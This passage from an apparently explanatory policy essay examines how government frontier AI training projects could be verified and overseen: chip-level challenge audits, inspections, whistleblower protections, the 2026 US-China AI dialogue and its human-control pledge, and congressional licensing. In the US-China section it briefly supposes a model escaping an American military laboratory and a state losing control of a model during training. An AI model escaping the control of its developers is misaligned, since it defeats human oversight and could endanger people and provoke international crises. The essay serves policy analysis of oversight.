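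Inspectors could check that from inside. Belfield describes a method for data centres in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work, which should make the method more acceptable at a secret site. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant features on the chips, but would start with continuous physical access for inspectors because those features still need development. Training could also become harder to tell from ordinary use, because in reinforcement learning the model produces huge amounts of text, much as it does for customers.

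Inspectors can only visit places they know about, so for hidden sites Scher and colleagues rely on intelligence agencies and challenge inspections, which one state demands of another at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed these inspections since 1997, but no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments seem reluctant to make an accusation that an inspection might not confirm.

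Governments can hide chips more easily than people, because any of the engineers, security staff and technicians a frontier project needs might talk. But whistleblower laws generally protect people who report wrongdoing, and staff on a lawfully exempt project would have no wrongdoing to report, even if they thought the model was dangerous. A draft Defense Department programme would partly solve this. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says that service members, civilian employees and contractors could make protected disclosures about AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The draft covers weaknesses that create safety risks, so an engineer would not have to show that anyone had broken a rule.

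Verification is therefore fairly promising for a domestic regulator with legal access, and for very large foreign sites. Its prospects are poor for a foreign project with a few thousand chips inside an existing weapons laboratory. On Kaplan's figures, a project of that size could already be large enough to matter.

### What the United States and China said in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026, and neither produced a limit on what a state may build. In Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to create a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach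 eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it an AI dialogue and adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

The U.S.-China incident channel could eventually matter for exempt projects. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. If a model escaped from an American military laboratory, a quick warning might persuade China that it was an accident and not an attack. But the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which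 incidents would qualify, or what would follow an alert. To warn about a secret model, a government would also have to admit that it existed. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying by November 11 that the dialogue had begun.

The second summit took place in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called on the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xinhua, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). The next day Bessent announced a more specific understanding, telling CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne,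 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

This promise is about using AI in war, so a laboratory could spend a year training the most capable model in the world without breaking it, provided that a person approved any attack the model later planned. Xi's phrase could also cover training, because a state might lose control of a model at that stage. Neither government attached a compute threshold, an inspection or a definition to it. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, more than a week after the summit, that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

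Bessent also said the understanding did not affect the competition. He said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because that lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Command, leaks, speed and rivals

Congress could probably require the military to get a licence before training an AI model. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, fund them and make rules to govern them. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, and Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Defence officials could object that a domestic regulator should not be able to overrule the president as commander in chief, but training a model over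 several months is closer to building a ship than to ordering an attack. Their objection is much stronger against a rule on how commanders use a model in battle.

A law could reduce the conflict by letting the president personally override the regulator's refusal, in writing and with notice to Congress. The veto would then become a strong warning, and the president would be responsible for ignoring it. The regulator could not stop a president who is determined to build the model, but that seems a reasonable concession for a law that a president might sign.

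Leaks are a serious risk. Scher and colleagues, who support oversight, list the exposure of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own proposed agreement. Each inspector is another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit, and a stolen description of a training method might save a rival months of work. The risk seems manageable for domestic oversight. A dozen inspectors would add little to the hundreds of people already on a large project, and few would need access to the model's parameters or code, because most of their work concerns chips, security and test results. Foreign inspectors at a weapons laboratory are a much harder problem. They would learn less from counting chips and sending the chips coded challenges than from reading files, but they would still learn where the machines were and how many there were.

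The strength of the objection about speed depends on what the oversight is for. Belfield argues that a review adds little delay, because only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, each does so once or twice a year, and they plan the runs long in advance. The same should hold for an agency. A regulator could review the plan while technicians installed the chips, and 15 days' notice to Congress is short compared with the one to three years a project may need to catch up. Such a review may catch a dangerous design, but it would not slow the project, and the government would still pass the level at which companies had stopped. To make the slowdown last, the law would have to apply the companies' cap to the government as well, which would cause the delay that defence officials fear.

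The hardest objection to answer is that a rival might not comply. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the government stopped along with the companies, the country would have nothing in reserve. One reply is that an exempt American project could push China to go faster. Another is to make the government's cap conditional, so that it lapses if intelligence agencies find a rival training above the limit. A conditional cap is easier to defend politically, but the agencies judging whether the rival had cheated would be the same ones that would run the exempt project. They would also have to judge foreign sites of the kind that are hardest to inspect.

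Scher and colleagues accept that a country cannot solve this alone. They propose that the United States and China stop together, then use sanctions and, if necessary, direct disruption against anyone who continues. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.
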